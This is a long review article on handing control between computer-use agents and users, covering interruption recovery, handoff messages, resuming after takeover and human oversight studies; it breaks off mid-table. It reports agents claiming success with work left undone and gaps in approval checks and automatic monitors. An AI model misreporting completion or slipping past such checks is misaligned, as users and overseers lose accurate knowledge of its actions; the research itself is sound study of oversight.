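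The test favoured the table because participants had to report changes, and the table listed exactly those changes without errors. An agent's log might miss something important or bury it among a hundred clicks. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) also suspected that the replay did badly because it highlighted nothing and people couldn't choose which part to watch. They built a timeline with a bookmark for each event and tested it with people supervising four simulated drones.

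In a drone study by Scott and colleagues, participants with a timeline noticed 90% of the events that occurred while they were away, while those without one noticed 75%. Only nine students took part, so this is weak evidence, but their feedback is useful. They found the timeline cluttered, relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets, and mostly ignored routine drone updates. The researchers advise showing only events that matter to the goal.

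They also advise linking past events to the current state. In one of their scenarios, a danger zone had been moving south during the interruption, which the current map alone couldn't show, so the safer route was around the north side. Similarly, a user may need to decide quickly on a £74 fare if it was £60 an hour ago, but not if it has been £74 all week.

### Sidekick

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system for people who do other work while a computer-use agent runs. A small window stays on top of the user's other programs and shows a one-sentence summary, a picture of the agent's screen and a background colour.

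After each action, a model that can read images compares the screen before and after, and counts an error if the screen does not show the intended result, for example because nothing happened. The display starts green and turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent and waits for the user. This lets the agent recover from a few failed clicks by itself, but a single serious mistake won't change the colour.

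When the user returns, Sidekick plays a narrated replay of the agent's actions. A model writes the narration from the agent's messages and screenshots, and attaches a step number to each part so that Sidekick can show the right screenshot and mark the right click as the voice describes it. The agent stays paused until the replay ends. Sidekick then colours the places where the agent worked, from green for earlier actions to blue for recent ones. Users can choose to get the summary as text. If they stay to watch the agent, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and adds sounds for clicks and typing.

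Thirty people, with an average age of 22.6, took part in a test of Sidekick, each completing eight sessions of eight minutes. They solved two-digit arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into three columns of a spreadsheet. Chang and colleagues instructed the agent to put two errors into each column of 16 entries. Each correct entry earned 3 points and each wrong one lost 12, while each arithmetic answer gained or lost 1 point. Participants did two sessions entirely by hand and two with each of three displays: an ordinary chat, a chat with a small added window showing text summaries in a fixed colour, and Sidekick.

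| Average per session | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Time per visit to the agent | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |

Sidekick's users had significantly fewer errors and higher spreadsheet scores than users of chat or peripheral text, and their arithmetic didn't suffer. Their total score was significantly higher than with peripheral text, but their lead of about 14 points over chat was not significant (*p* = .079). Visit times did not differ significantly. The average score for working by hand was 115 points. Average scores were higher with all three displays, though not significantly so for peripheral text.

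The apparent size of Sidekick's lead depends largely on the scoring rules. Correcting a wrong entry is worth 15 points, so 1.2 fewer errors should add 18 points, close to the 19.5-point lead over chat on the spreadsheet. Chang and colleagues chose the heavy penalty because people in their pilot studies overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller. Users with less at stake might check the agent's work less carefully, whichever display they had.

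Participants rated Sidekick as more helpful for multitasking and for noticing errors in time. Ratings of trust, confidence and workload did not differ between the three displays. One participant complained that peripheral text, with its unchanging colour, "made it seem everything was fine." Another found Sidekick distracting and preferred the plain chat.

The study tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it can't show whether the replay helped. Twenty-one participants said the colours made the agent's state clear and helped them step in. But the display turns yellow only after four errors in a row, so the two planted errors in a column could not trigger it by themselves. The colours may have helped mainly when the agent got stuck, and people may have found the planted errors through the replay, the marks on recent cells or their own checks. Comparing Sidekick with and without the replay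 would show whether the replay helps, especially if the researchers also measured how long people took to make their first correct decision after returning.

Under the memory model, the small window might also help by bringing the task to mind at each glance. If the traveller looked at it four times during the 20 minutes, for one second each time, *n* would rise from 20 to 60 and *m* from −0.55 to 0.55. The traveller could then recall the booking without a reminder. However, the model predicts that a more active memory of the booking would compete with the report.

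### One lasting view of the task

A replay shows what the agent did, but a user who returns briefly may only want to know the task's current state. In a chat, they may have to scroll through old messages to find it. In *Calm Agent*, Jin and colleagues propose giving each task one lasting record that the user can open at any time.

The record contains the goal, its limits, the current state, the actions available and a history. The user can "delegate" by stating or changing the goal in words, "adjust" by using a control such as a pause button, and "check" by reading the current state. All three work on the same record, so if the traveller raised the price limit to £90, the agent would continue the same booking under the new limit, and the next check would show it. A question from the agent also stays attached to the task until the user deals with it.

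Jin and colleagues want controls to keep their place and meaning between visits, so that users can rely on what they learned last time. If the agent can't tell what state the task is in, the display should show that uncertainty. Otherwise, a stale "in progress" label could keep the user waiting for an agent that has stopped.

Jin and colleagues' desktop prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without activity. Moving the pointer over the label reveals the task's status and controls. They have not reported a user study. Their four demonstrations play music, show clocks and a countdown, look up how many stars a software project has, and compare share prices. None involves a half-finished transaction, where regaining context is harder and a mistake is more serious.

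*Richard* (2026) presents a similar idea for phones, where people mainly talk to the agent. One side of the screen shows the conversation and the other shows the tasks and their current states, so users can check progress without rereading what they said.

### How much of the screen to show

A user who returns to make one decision may not need the whole page. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a phone agent that works in the background and brings up a display when it needs the user. It can show the app's full screen, part of it, or an interface that the agent generates. In early studies, users preferred this arrangement to an agent that always took over the screen or always worked in the background, but the best type of display depended on the task.

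For the train booking, a generated screen showing two fares and their refund terms might be enough for the user to choose a ticket. At payment, the full page would be safer, because a generated screen, like a written summary, could leave out an extra charge.

In a controlled study, 18 of 21 participants (85.7%) preferred AgentLens. It also had the best usability score, and participants rated their intention to use it at 6.43 out of 7. These results show what people liked, which isn't enough, because people in the naval experiment kept choosing a replay that slowed them down.

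### What a handoff message needs

A handoff message needs six pieces of information. No study described here has tested this exact combination, but each piece addresses a difficulty a returning user faces.

- The goal, in the user's own words, because those words were present when the user formed it and can therefore bring it back to mind.
- What the agent has done towards the goal. Scott and colleagues' advice applies here, so the message should mention the train it chose but not the menus it opened.
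- What has changed outside the browser, such as a charge to a card, an email sent or an old ticket cancelled. The current page may show none of these.
- Why the agent stopped, so the user knows which part of the situation to examine.
- What the user must do, and by when.
- What will happen next, whether the user answers or not.

The last item comes from situation awareness, which for users, as for drivers, includes knowing what is likely to happen next. A user who doesn't know whether "Continue" fills in another page or buys the ticket can't judge how carefully to check before pressing it.

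The message should also distinguish what the agent has confirmed from what it attempted. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns that an agent's report that it has finished often doesn't match the real state of the application. The program can reduce this risk by taking the time of a click from its log and the price from the current page, instead of relying on the model's memory. It can also check the result elsewhere, for example on the page that lists a customer's tickets.

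### Two messages about the same booking

At 14:02, with the traveller's approval, the agent clicked "Pay" for a £74 refundable ticket. The rail company's site showed an error and a "Try again" button. It is now 14:05, and the site is holding the seat until 14:20. A poor message might read:

> There was a problem with your booking. Please take over to continue.

A good one might read:

> Could you check your banking app for a £74 train payment and your email for a ticket? Your seat is on hold until 14:20. You asked for "a seat from Leeds to London on Friday morning for under £80", and I reserved one on the 08:15 with the refundable fare you chose. I clicked "Pay" once, at 14:02, and the site showed an error. At 14:04, your account on the site listed no ticket. I can't see your bank account or email, so I don't know whether the payment went through. I stopped because paying again could charge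 you twice, and I'd ask you not to click "Try again" yet. If you find a payment or a ticket, you can choose "I found one" and I won't pay again. If not, you can choose "I found neither" and I'll ask you to approve one more attempt. If you don't answer by 14:20, I'll let the seat go and won't try to buy another.

The good message starts with the task and the deadline because a phone alert may show only the first line or two. A traveller who sees only "There was a problem" has no reason to open the message within 15 minutes, and might reasonably finish the report first and lose the seat.

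The traveller's original words identify the booking, which matters if the traveller has several agents running. Showing the £80 limit next to the £74 price lets them see that the agent kept to the instruction. The poor message omits the train and the fare, so a careful traveller would have to go back through the booking pages to check them, and might lose the reservation by doing so.

The most important difference concerns the payment. Someone who takes over after reading the poor message sees an error and a "Try again" button. They are likely to press it, because nothing on the page shows that the bank may already have taken £74. The good message describes the one attempt, what the agent saw afterwards and what it couldn't see. It doesn't claim that the payment failed, because an error page and an empty ticket list don't prove that.

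"A problem" could mean an expired card, a CAPTCHA or a sold-out train, and each would need a different response. The risk of paying twice explains why the traveller has to check their bank account and why the agent didn't try again, which might otherwise look like a fault.

The poor message also uses the wrong kind of handoff. "Take over" sends the traveller to the browser, but the missing information is in their banking app and email. The good message has a question they can answer from a phone by pressing one of two buttons. It could still mislead them if the payment is slow to appear in the app, which is one reason for the agent to ask again before a second attempt.

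"Continue" is ambiguous in the poor message. It could mean that the agent will wait while the traveller fixes the payment, or that it will try to pay again as soon as the traveller hands control back. Neither button in the good message buys anything by itself, so the traveller can tap either one without worrying about spending another £74.

The good message is much longer and would probably take most people under a minute to read. That length is reasonable for a possible double payment but excessive for a choice between two seats. For a minor question, the agent could put the goal, the question and the possible answers in the alert and leave the rest in the task's record.

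## How does the agent resume after the user has acted?

An agent plans its next steps before it hands over control, and the plan may be out of date by the time the user gives control back. Suppose a browser agent has filled in a booking from Leeds to London and asks the traveller to take over and type the card number. It plans to click "Pay" afterwards and then add the journey to the traveller's calendar, but the traveller might do something other than what it asked.

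| What the traveller did | What the agent finds | What the old plan could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the card number | The payment page, ready to submit | A correct booking |
| Typed the number and also pressed "Pay" | A confirmation page, or the site's home page | A second ticket |
| Switched to a later train | A payment page with a new time and price | The right ticket, but the wrong time in the calendar |
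| Went to read the luggage rules | A page about luggage | A new booking, although the old one is still in the basket |

Agents do worse when a task starts from an unusual point. In *WorldGUI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 500 variants of 111 tasks in Windows programs and websites by changing the starting point. In some variants a script had already completed a few steps, and in others it had opened an unrelated page or menu. The published rates imply that the researchers' own agent, running on GPT-5.1, completed about 68% of the original tasks and 41% of the variants. Even with some steps already completed, it succeeded only 52% of the time. Four human experts also did somewhat worse on the variants, completing about 84% compared with 92% of the original tasks.

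If an agent follows a planned step to open a menu that is already open, its click closes the menu. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues' agent looks at the screen before each planned step and decides whether to carry out, skip or rewrite it. A version running on GPT-4o completed 26.0% of all tasks with this check and 19.8% without it.

### From the handback to the next click

The agent first needs to know that the user has finished. In Cloudflare's sample code, the script with a "Done" button prints "Login successful" and continues without checking the page, even if the user selected "Done" by mistake. The simpler version waits for a username to appear in the page's code. This confirms the login, but the script could start clicking while the user is still reading a security notice. Waiting for the button and then checking the page would be safer.

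The script also receives a message if the time limit for the handoff runs out. The user may still be typing at that point, so the script should check with them before continuing. A design that relies only on a button has the opposite weakness, because the agent can't resume if the user forgets to press it. In Bytebot, an agent that operates a whole desktop, users have to release control themselves. If they leave the task's page without doing so, the task gets stuck, according to Bytebot's undated guide *Takeover Mode*.

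After the user acts, the agent needs a new screenshot and should drop any action it planned from the old one. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a system that enforces this by canceling an action if the screen changes before the action can run. The agent receives an error message stating that the action did not run and why. It also keeps what it read on the earlier screen, which may still be useful.

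To work out what the user did, the agent can compare the new screen with the last one it saw before the takeover, but this can miss changes that don't appear on screen. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents undo their own mistakes, gives the example of a changed settings file. It counts two states as equal only if they look the same and the same later actions lead to the same result from both.

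An agent can't run that test on a payment, because the test would be another purchase. It can instead look for evidence in, for example, the account's list of bookings, the basket or the folder of sent emails. It should do this before it changes anything, since opening a list of bookings is harmless.

With this evidence, the agent can sort the task into what the user or agent has finished, what the user has decided, and what remains. If the payment page now shows the 10:15 train instead of the 08:15, the traveller presumably chose the later one. The agent can keep the change and put 10:15 in the calendar. It shouldn't switch back to the 08:15 just because it had planned to book it.

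Sometimes the evidence fits several explanations. An empty basket could mean that the traveller bought the ticket, removed it, or took so long that the site released the seat. If the list of bookings doesn't show which of these happened, the agent should ask, "Did you buy the ticket, or do you still need one?" The traveller can answer in a second, whereas a wrong guess could cost them the price of a ticket.

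### Recording what the user does

A record of what the user did during the takeover would leave the agent with much less to work out. Bytebot logs every click, drag, scroll and keystroke in the same format as the agent's own actions, and takes a screenshot for each one. It also captures the screen before and after each action, so users can work at normal speed. Bytebot encourages users to explain in the chat what they are clicking and why, because the log doesn't include their reasons.

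*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that also shows the model what the user did. Guo and colleagues later used the extension to collect their data on interventions. The agent highlights and explains its next action, then carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects. If the user pauses the agent, the extension starts recording clicks, typing, scrolling and visits to new pages. A language model removes stray movements from this log and rewrites the rest as actions the agent could have taken. When the user presses "resume", the agent sees these actions in its history along with its own.

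In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find a post in a forum about space. It opens the list of forums but can't find the right one. The user pauses the agent, goes to the forum and presses "resume". The agent's history now includes the user's steps, so it doesn't need to search the list again. It finds the post and opens its comments.

Because ChatGPT agent took no screenshots during a takeover, it had to infer what the user had done from the page it saw afterward. OpenAI warned that the agent might have to set up the run again or prompt the user a second time if it couldn't resume.

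The missing record matters little for a login, because the signed-in page usually shows that the login worked. But if the traveller makes a payment and then opens another page, the agent may see no sign of the purchase. Bytebot's log would include the click on "Pay" and the confirmation page that followed.

That log would also include the card number. Bytebot warns users not to enter anything during a takeover that they don't want in a screenshot. For logins, it offers a separate Desktop tab where it records nothing. This works if the user knows in advance which accounts the task needs, but it doesn't help with a card number halfway through a booking. CowPilot also records the text users type, so a password typed during a pause could presumably reach the model.

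A program could record less and still prevent most misunderstandings. For the train booking, it could save only the facts that the traveller pressed "Pay" at 14:11 and reached a page with a booking reference, and discard everything the traveller typed. It could also record nothing and let the user add a sentence when handing back control, such as "I've paid, and I switched to the 10:15." This reveals only what the user chooses to share, but users will sometimes forget to mention an important change.

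### CowPilot's results

Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of website copies for testing agents. They used two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 8B. The table gives the average number of steps per task.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
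| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o, people did 15.2% of the steps, and the success rate was about twice that of the agent alone. With Llama, they did 47% of the steps and still completed fewer tasks than a person working alone. A weak agent can therefore make a task harder to finish, perhaps because the person also has to repair its mistakes.

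The step counts don't include the time people spent watching. Someone who took one step in a task may also have looked at six proposed actions, for up to five seconds each. People didn't always hand the work back to the agent. GPT-4o took the last step in 52% of tasks, so users must have finished many of the others themselves, like the people in CowCorpus who tended to keep control. Llama took the last step in only 5%.

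The users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well and did the tasks both with and without the agent. The agent marked its own work as a success or failure, though the user could correct it. If each author did every task, the difference between 95% success with the agent and 89% for a person alone is about five runs out of 81. The much larger gain over GPT-4o alone is harder to attribute to chance. It shows that a person's help was valuable, but not that giving the model a record of their actions was, because Ou and colleagues didn't test CowPilot without that record.

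### Finishing only what remains

An agent that is unsure how much of a task is done could start again, but this wastes finished work and often gives worse results. Bang and colleagues had an agent retry tasks it had failed. With only a few attempts, it succeeded more often from a restored earlier point than from the beginning. Starting again can also repeat a purchase or send an email twice.

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that avoids restarting a task by working out exactly what remains. The method is for tasks that a cheap model begins and a stronger one finishes. In the paper's example, a user wants to pay an invoice and send someone the receipt. The first model suggests invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. The second model takes over before anyone has sent the receipt.

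INV-42 is a confirmed choice, which became binding when the user agreed to it, before any money had moved. A confirmed choice limits what the agent may do next, so it can't pay another invoice instead. The payment is a completed effect, and the evidence for it is a receipt from the payment system. The agent must not repeat a completed effect, even though the user asked it to pay INV-42.

Let *B* be the confirmed choices, *K* the completed effects and *O* the jobs still to do. A valid way to finish the task must

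- work from the current state,
- respect everything in *B* and *K*, and
- complete everything in *O*.

Sending the receipt and checking that it arrived meets all three conditions. Paying again violates *K*, and reporting success without sending the receipt leaves a job in *O*.

Before the second model proposes anything, the program lists what is fixed and what remains, then freezes the list so that the model can't drop a job by leaving it out. The model then plans all the remaining work, trying it out on a copy of the system if one is available. The program checks the whole plan against the list before it allows any change to the real system. During the work, the program counts a job as done only when the real system returns evidence.

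Checking the whole plan at once is important because a program that checks one action at a time can't detect missing steps. It can block a second payment when the model proposes it, but if the plan never sends the receipt, there is no action to check.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tasks, including customer service for shops and airlines. When GPT-5.4-mini began each task and GPT-5.5 finished it where necessary, the pair succeeded on 70.8% of tasks on average. GPT-5.5 alone succeeded on about the same share, 69.6%, but the pair cost only 34.6% as much.

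The researchers also had GPT-5.5 take over at the same points without the method, then added the method's stages one by one. This comparison is more useful for understanding how to resume.

| What GPT-5.5 had when it took over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None of the three stages | 58.9% |
| The frozen list | 62.1% |
| The list and a full plan for the rest | 65.4% |
| The list, the full plan and the check before any change | 70.8% |

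Each stage helped, and the final check helped most. The weak point is the list itself, because freezing it can't restore a job the program missed. In an audit, the list included 62 of the 68 lasting changes the tasks required and missed six that the conversation only implied. Later checks stopped four of those tasks, but in two the agent reported success with work undone.

These agents used software tools that return a structured receipt for each action. A browser agent usually gets only a page and has to read the booking reference from it. The method also assumes that agents did all the earlier work. If a user pays during a takeover, the agent's log contains no receipt, so the agent has to find one.

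### A ticket the traveller has already bought

Suppose the traveller chose the non-refundable £52 ticket for the 08:15, and the agent asked them to type the card number. The traveller typed it, let the site save the card, and pressed "Pay" at 14:11. A booking reference appeared. The traveller then clicked the site's logo to look for the luggage rules, gave up, and returned control to the agent while on the home page.

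A naive agent sees a home page and an empty basket. The next step in its plan is to click "Pay", but there is no payment page, so it concludes that the site lost the booking. It finds the 08:15 again, chooses the same fare and reaches the payment page. This time the card is already there, so it clicks "Pay" and buys the traveller a second ticket, bringing the total spent to £104.

Each step looks reasonable by itself. The agent chose the right train, respected the price limit and recovered from what looked like a fault. Asking the traveller to confirm the second payment might prevent the mistake, but not reliably, because someone who has just bought a ticket for the 08:15 could think it was a delayed request about that purchase and approve it.

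A careful agent opens the account's list of bookings before it touches the basket. It finds a ticket for Friday's 08:15, bought at 14:11, and sorts the task like this:

| Part of the task | Status | Evidence | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 08:15 and the £52 fare | Confirmed choice | The traveller's earlier answer, and the ticket | Keeps it |
| The payment | Completed effect | The ticket in the list of bookings | Never repeats it |
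| The calendar entry | Still to do | No entry for Friday morning | Adds it, then checks that it is there |

The check takes a few seconds and is worthwhile even if a purchase seems unlikely. If there were only a 5% chance that the traveller had paid, buying again without checking would lose 0.05 × £52 = £2.60 on average. If the list showed no ticket, the agent should still ask the traveller, because the payment could be in progress.

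The program around the model can also repeat an action, even if the model makes no mistake. LangGraph, the toolkit that lets an agent pause for days, divides an agent's work into units called nodes. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns that when the agent resumes, the paused node restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If a node reserves a seat and then pauses for approval, the agent may reserve a second seat when the approval arrives.

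LangChain advises developers to put each operation with outside effects into a separate task. The program saves the task's result and, when it resumes, reuses that result instead of repeating the work. LangChain also advises making operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting the number of tickets to one is idempotent, but clicking "Add a ticket" is not. A browser agent can sometimes choose the idempotent control, but most sites have only one "Pay" button, so the agent usually has no such choice when paying.

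### Notes for the next agent

Research on handoffs between agents gives some idea of how much a record of earlier work helps. In *Handoff Debt* (June 2026), KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent as it worked on 75 software bugs. They stopped it at up to three points in each task, such as after its first edit or first test result, for a total of 181 handoff points. A second agent then continued from the same files with either no record, the first agent's full log, a prose summary, or notes under fixed headings such as changed files and test results.

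The table compares each record with no record for three models that acted as the second agent. An event is one action by the model or one reply from a tool.

| Record | Reduction in median events | Gain in faults fixed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 57–59% | 6.1–14.9 |
| Prose summary | 30–46% | 1.7–9.4 |
| Notes with fixed headings | 20–44% | 1.1–10.5 |

All the records saved the second agent a lot of work, because without one it had to inspect the files and rerun tests to find out what the first agent had tried. The effect on success was smaller and less certain. For two of the three models, the gains from either kind of notes could have been due to chance. The full log helped most, but it made the second agent's first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with roughly 10,000 for the notes.

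At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already fixed the fault. The second agent had to recognise this and avoid breaking anything, much as a browser agent must when its user has already paid.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, October 2026) tests more closely whether the second agent respects earlier decisions and finished work. Its 739 tasks, written for the benchmark, cover conversations, orders in a simulated shop and progress on code. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. GPT-5.4's results depended on what it received from the first agent.

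| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| The most recent part of the record | 44.7% |
| Structured notes on facts, decisions, actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| The full record | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative. When GPT-5.4 was given the full record of what the first agent had seen and done, it failed many tasks that it passed when the researchers told it the correct state. A complete log is therefore not enough, because someone or something still has to work out from it where the task stands.

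The advantage of structured notes over the recent record is less certain. It appeared in all six models Li and colleagues tested. But when they added a requirement to report an order's status correctly, five of the six did worse with structured notes than with the recent record, though most of those differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 still did about six points better with structured notes.

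An agent can also repeat finished work even when its notes record that the work is complete. Li and colleagues examined 114 runs in which structured notes showed that the first agent had already updated a customer's address. In two, the second agent updated it again. Setting the same address twice is harmless, but an error rate of nearly 2% would be serious for payments. The program should therefore block a second payment itself instead of relying on the model to read its notes.

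KC and Budathoki's study and Li and colleagues' benchmark both examine one agent taking over from another. When a user takes over instead, the agent that resumes is usually the one that did the earlier work, so it already has most of the history and lacks only what the user did. But the user's actions are logged only if the product records them, whereas an agent leaves a full log.

### Changed minds

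Users may also want something different by the time they return control. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such changes in 165 web tasks. Usually 60% of the way through a task, a message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, and the other five models completed between 23% and 44%. Newer models probably do better. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then is unlikely to do so.

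An agent could also accept a change without making it on the page. For example, if a user changed the starting point of a route, the agent might acknowledge the new one but leave the old one in the "From" field, and then report the result for the old route. An agent that resumes should therefore compare the fields on the page with the user's latest request.

In these tests, the user always sent a message about the change. During a takeover, the user may change the page and press "resume" without sending one. The agent then has to notice the change and decide how it affects the rest of the task.

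### Edits to adopt, copies to leave alone

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) examines what users want an agent to do with their changes. In the study, the user and the agent worked on the same page at the same time in Figma, a design program. Unlike in a handoff, neither had to stop for the other.

Ten professional designers tried a first version of the agent. It detected changes to the page but not who had made them, and it sometimes misinterpreted the designers' edits or reversed them. Designers who saw this stopped intervening while the agent worked, even though they had ideas they wanted to add.

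The researchers then built CLEO, which keeps separate summaries of the user's changes and its own. When CLEO has been inactive, it checks for changes the user made in the meantime, as an agent should after a takeover. It revises its plan only if the user's changes conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO for 255 requests, and in about a third of them, the designer worked directly on the design or on parts of the agent's output while the agent was running.

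From the recordings and interviews, Son and colleagues propose different responses to different kinds of user action.

| What the user does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Edits the agent's work to show how it should look | Adopt the edit, and consider whether to apply it to similar parts |
| Copies unfinished work and edits the copy | Continue with the original and leave the copy alone |
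| Completes a step that the agent hasn't reached | Remove that step from the plan |

The researchers did not measure how often CLEO chose the right response or compare it directly with the first version. The designers were also doing creative work, where people often discover what they want by looking at a draft, which happens less in routine tasks such as renewing a parking permit.

The same distinctions are useful for a booking. The agent should skip adding the journey to the calendar if the traveller has already done so, and it should leave alone a hotel's site that the traveller has opened in another tab. An edit is harder to interpret. A traveller who changes the outward seat from the aisle to the window may want a window seat on the return journey too, or may only have wanted to move away from the toilets. The agent can keep the new outward seat without asking, but it should ask before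 changing the return seat.

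## Do handoffs reduce errors and lead to justified trust?

Suppose a browser agent picks the wrong date for a train ticket and asks the traveller to approve the payment. If the traveller notices the error and cancels, the handoff has prevented a mistake, but the traveller still has no ticket. If the date had been right, a traveller who approved without reading would have got the right ticket, and might be more likely to approve without reading next time.

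A handoff can succeed or fail on each of three measures: whether the task ends correctly, whether the user catches a problem when the agent stops, and whether the user's trust matches the agent's reliability. Trust is justified if people check the steps the agent often gets wrong and let it do the others unchecked.

Most studies address only part of this question. CowPilot and Magentic-UI completed more tasks with help from a real or simulated user, but completion rates don't show how many errors people catch when an agent asks for their input. PlowPilot's high ratings don't show whether its users' trust was justified. Sidekick's users left fewer errors in a spreadsheet but reported no more trust in the agent.

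### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, for example by pre-ticking a box that allows data sharing. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one such design, and first ran six agents on them. Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause the video, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task to reject them.

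The table shows the share of people who avoided the manipulation. The averages are calculated from the published rates.

| Manipulative design | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
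| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of all 16 designs | 72% | 85% |

Tang and colleagues report that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without the agent, and in two, people did worse when overseeing the agent. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so the difference for any single design is uncertain.

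Part of the improvement came from people giving up on the task. They often quit when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Quitting counted as avoiding the manipulation, even though the user didn't get the purchase or subscription. The study therefore shows that oversight prevented some harm, but it doesn't show that more tasks ended correctly.

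Operator also accounts for some of the avoided manipulation. In the first round of tests, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user at the other five, which are the five in the table. When people oversaw Operator, they avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on the 11 designs and 54% on the five. If the recorded runs were like the earlier ones, nearly half of the manipulations in the five designs worked even though Operator had stopped at the right moments. When Operator explicitly asked about an action, people usually looked at it and then confirmed it. However, the recording may have made approval too easy, because doing nothing counted as a yes, whereas a real agent waits for an answer.

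People also noticed less when overseeing the agent. In a questionnaire after each task, they reported no manipulation 66% of the time when overseeing Operator and 59% when working alone. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen people had to guess why the agent had made a choice. With the agent, participants avoided more manipulations but recognised fewer, so the experience may not have taught them when to be suspicious.

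### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents such as Claude Code, which may ask permission for dozens of commands in a session. A browser agent that asks only before payments would make far fewer requests.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how carefully they read, so the true figures may be worse. But most said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something, which suggests they were at least trying to save their attention for the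 riskier ones.

According to logs reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a careful user would approve just as many if 97% of requests were harmless. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may only want to change the plan, but they clearly don't approve everything by reflex.

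Anthropic also reports a direct test of people's attention. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and at one point replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

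Human review would have added little to the automatic check. Auto mode stopped 937 of the commands and let 116 through. Testers rejected only six of those 116, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a shell command is harder to judge than a page that says "Pay £74". But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during longer sessions, because the stakes were low from the start. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that people can't usefully approve actions every few steps, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

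### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code usage, as reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

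Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to supervise a familiar agent. But people who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the approval figures even if nobody changed their habits. The interruption rate also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

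Many users turn off approval requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't show what the user needed to know. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show the code in that file.

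The two problems probably reinforce each other. People learn little from reading a request that shows only a command, so they have less reason to read the next one.

### When users notice but cannot stop the agent

Catching a problem helps only if the user can then act on it. The taxonomy in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, from November 2026, draws on two public collections with 3,754 records of AI incidents. Two researchers searched the collections for agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They checked 950 candidates against news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people.

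The researchers checked 280 of the records the search had skipped and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 in all. All 23 fit the existing categories.

The taxonomy has 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several. Four of them concern stopping an agent or repairing the damage.

| Failure | Incidents | Incidents where the agent led the work | Example |
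|---|---|---|---|
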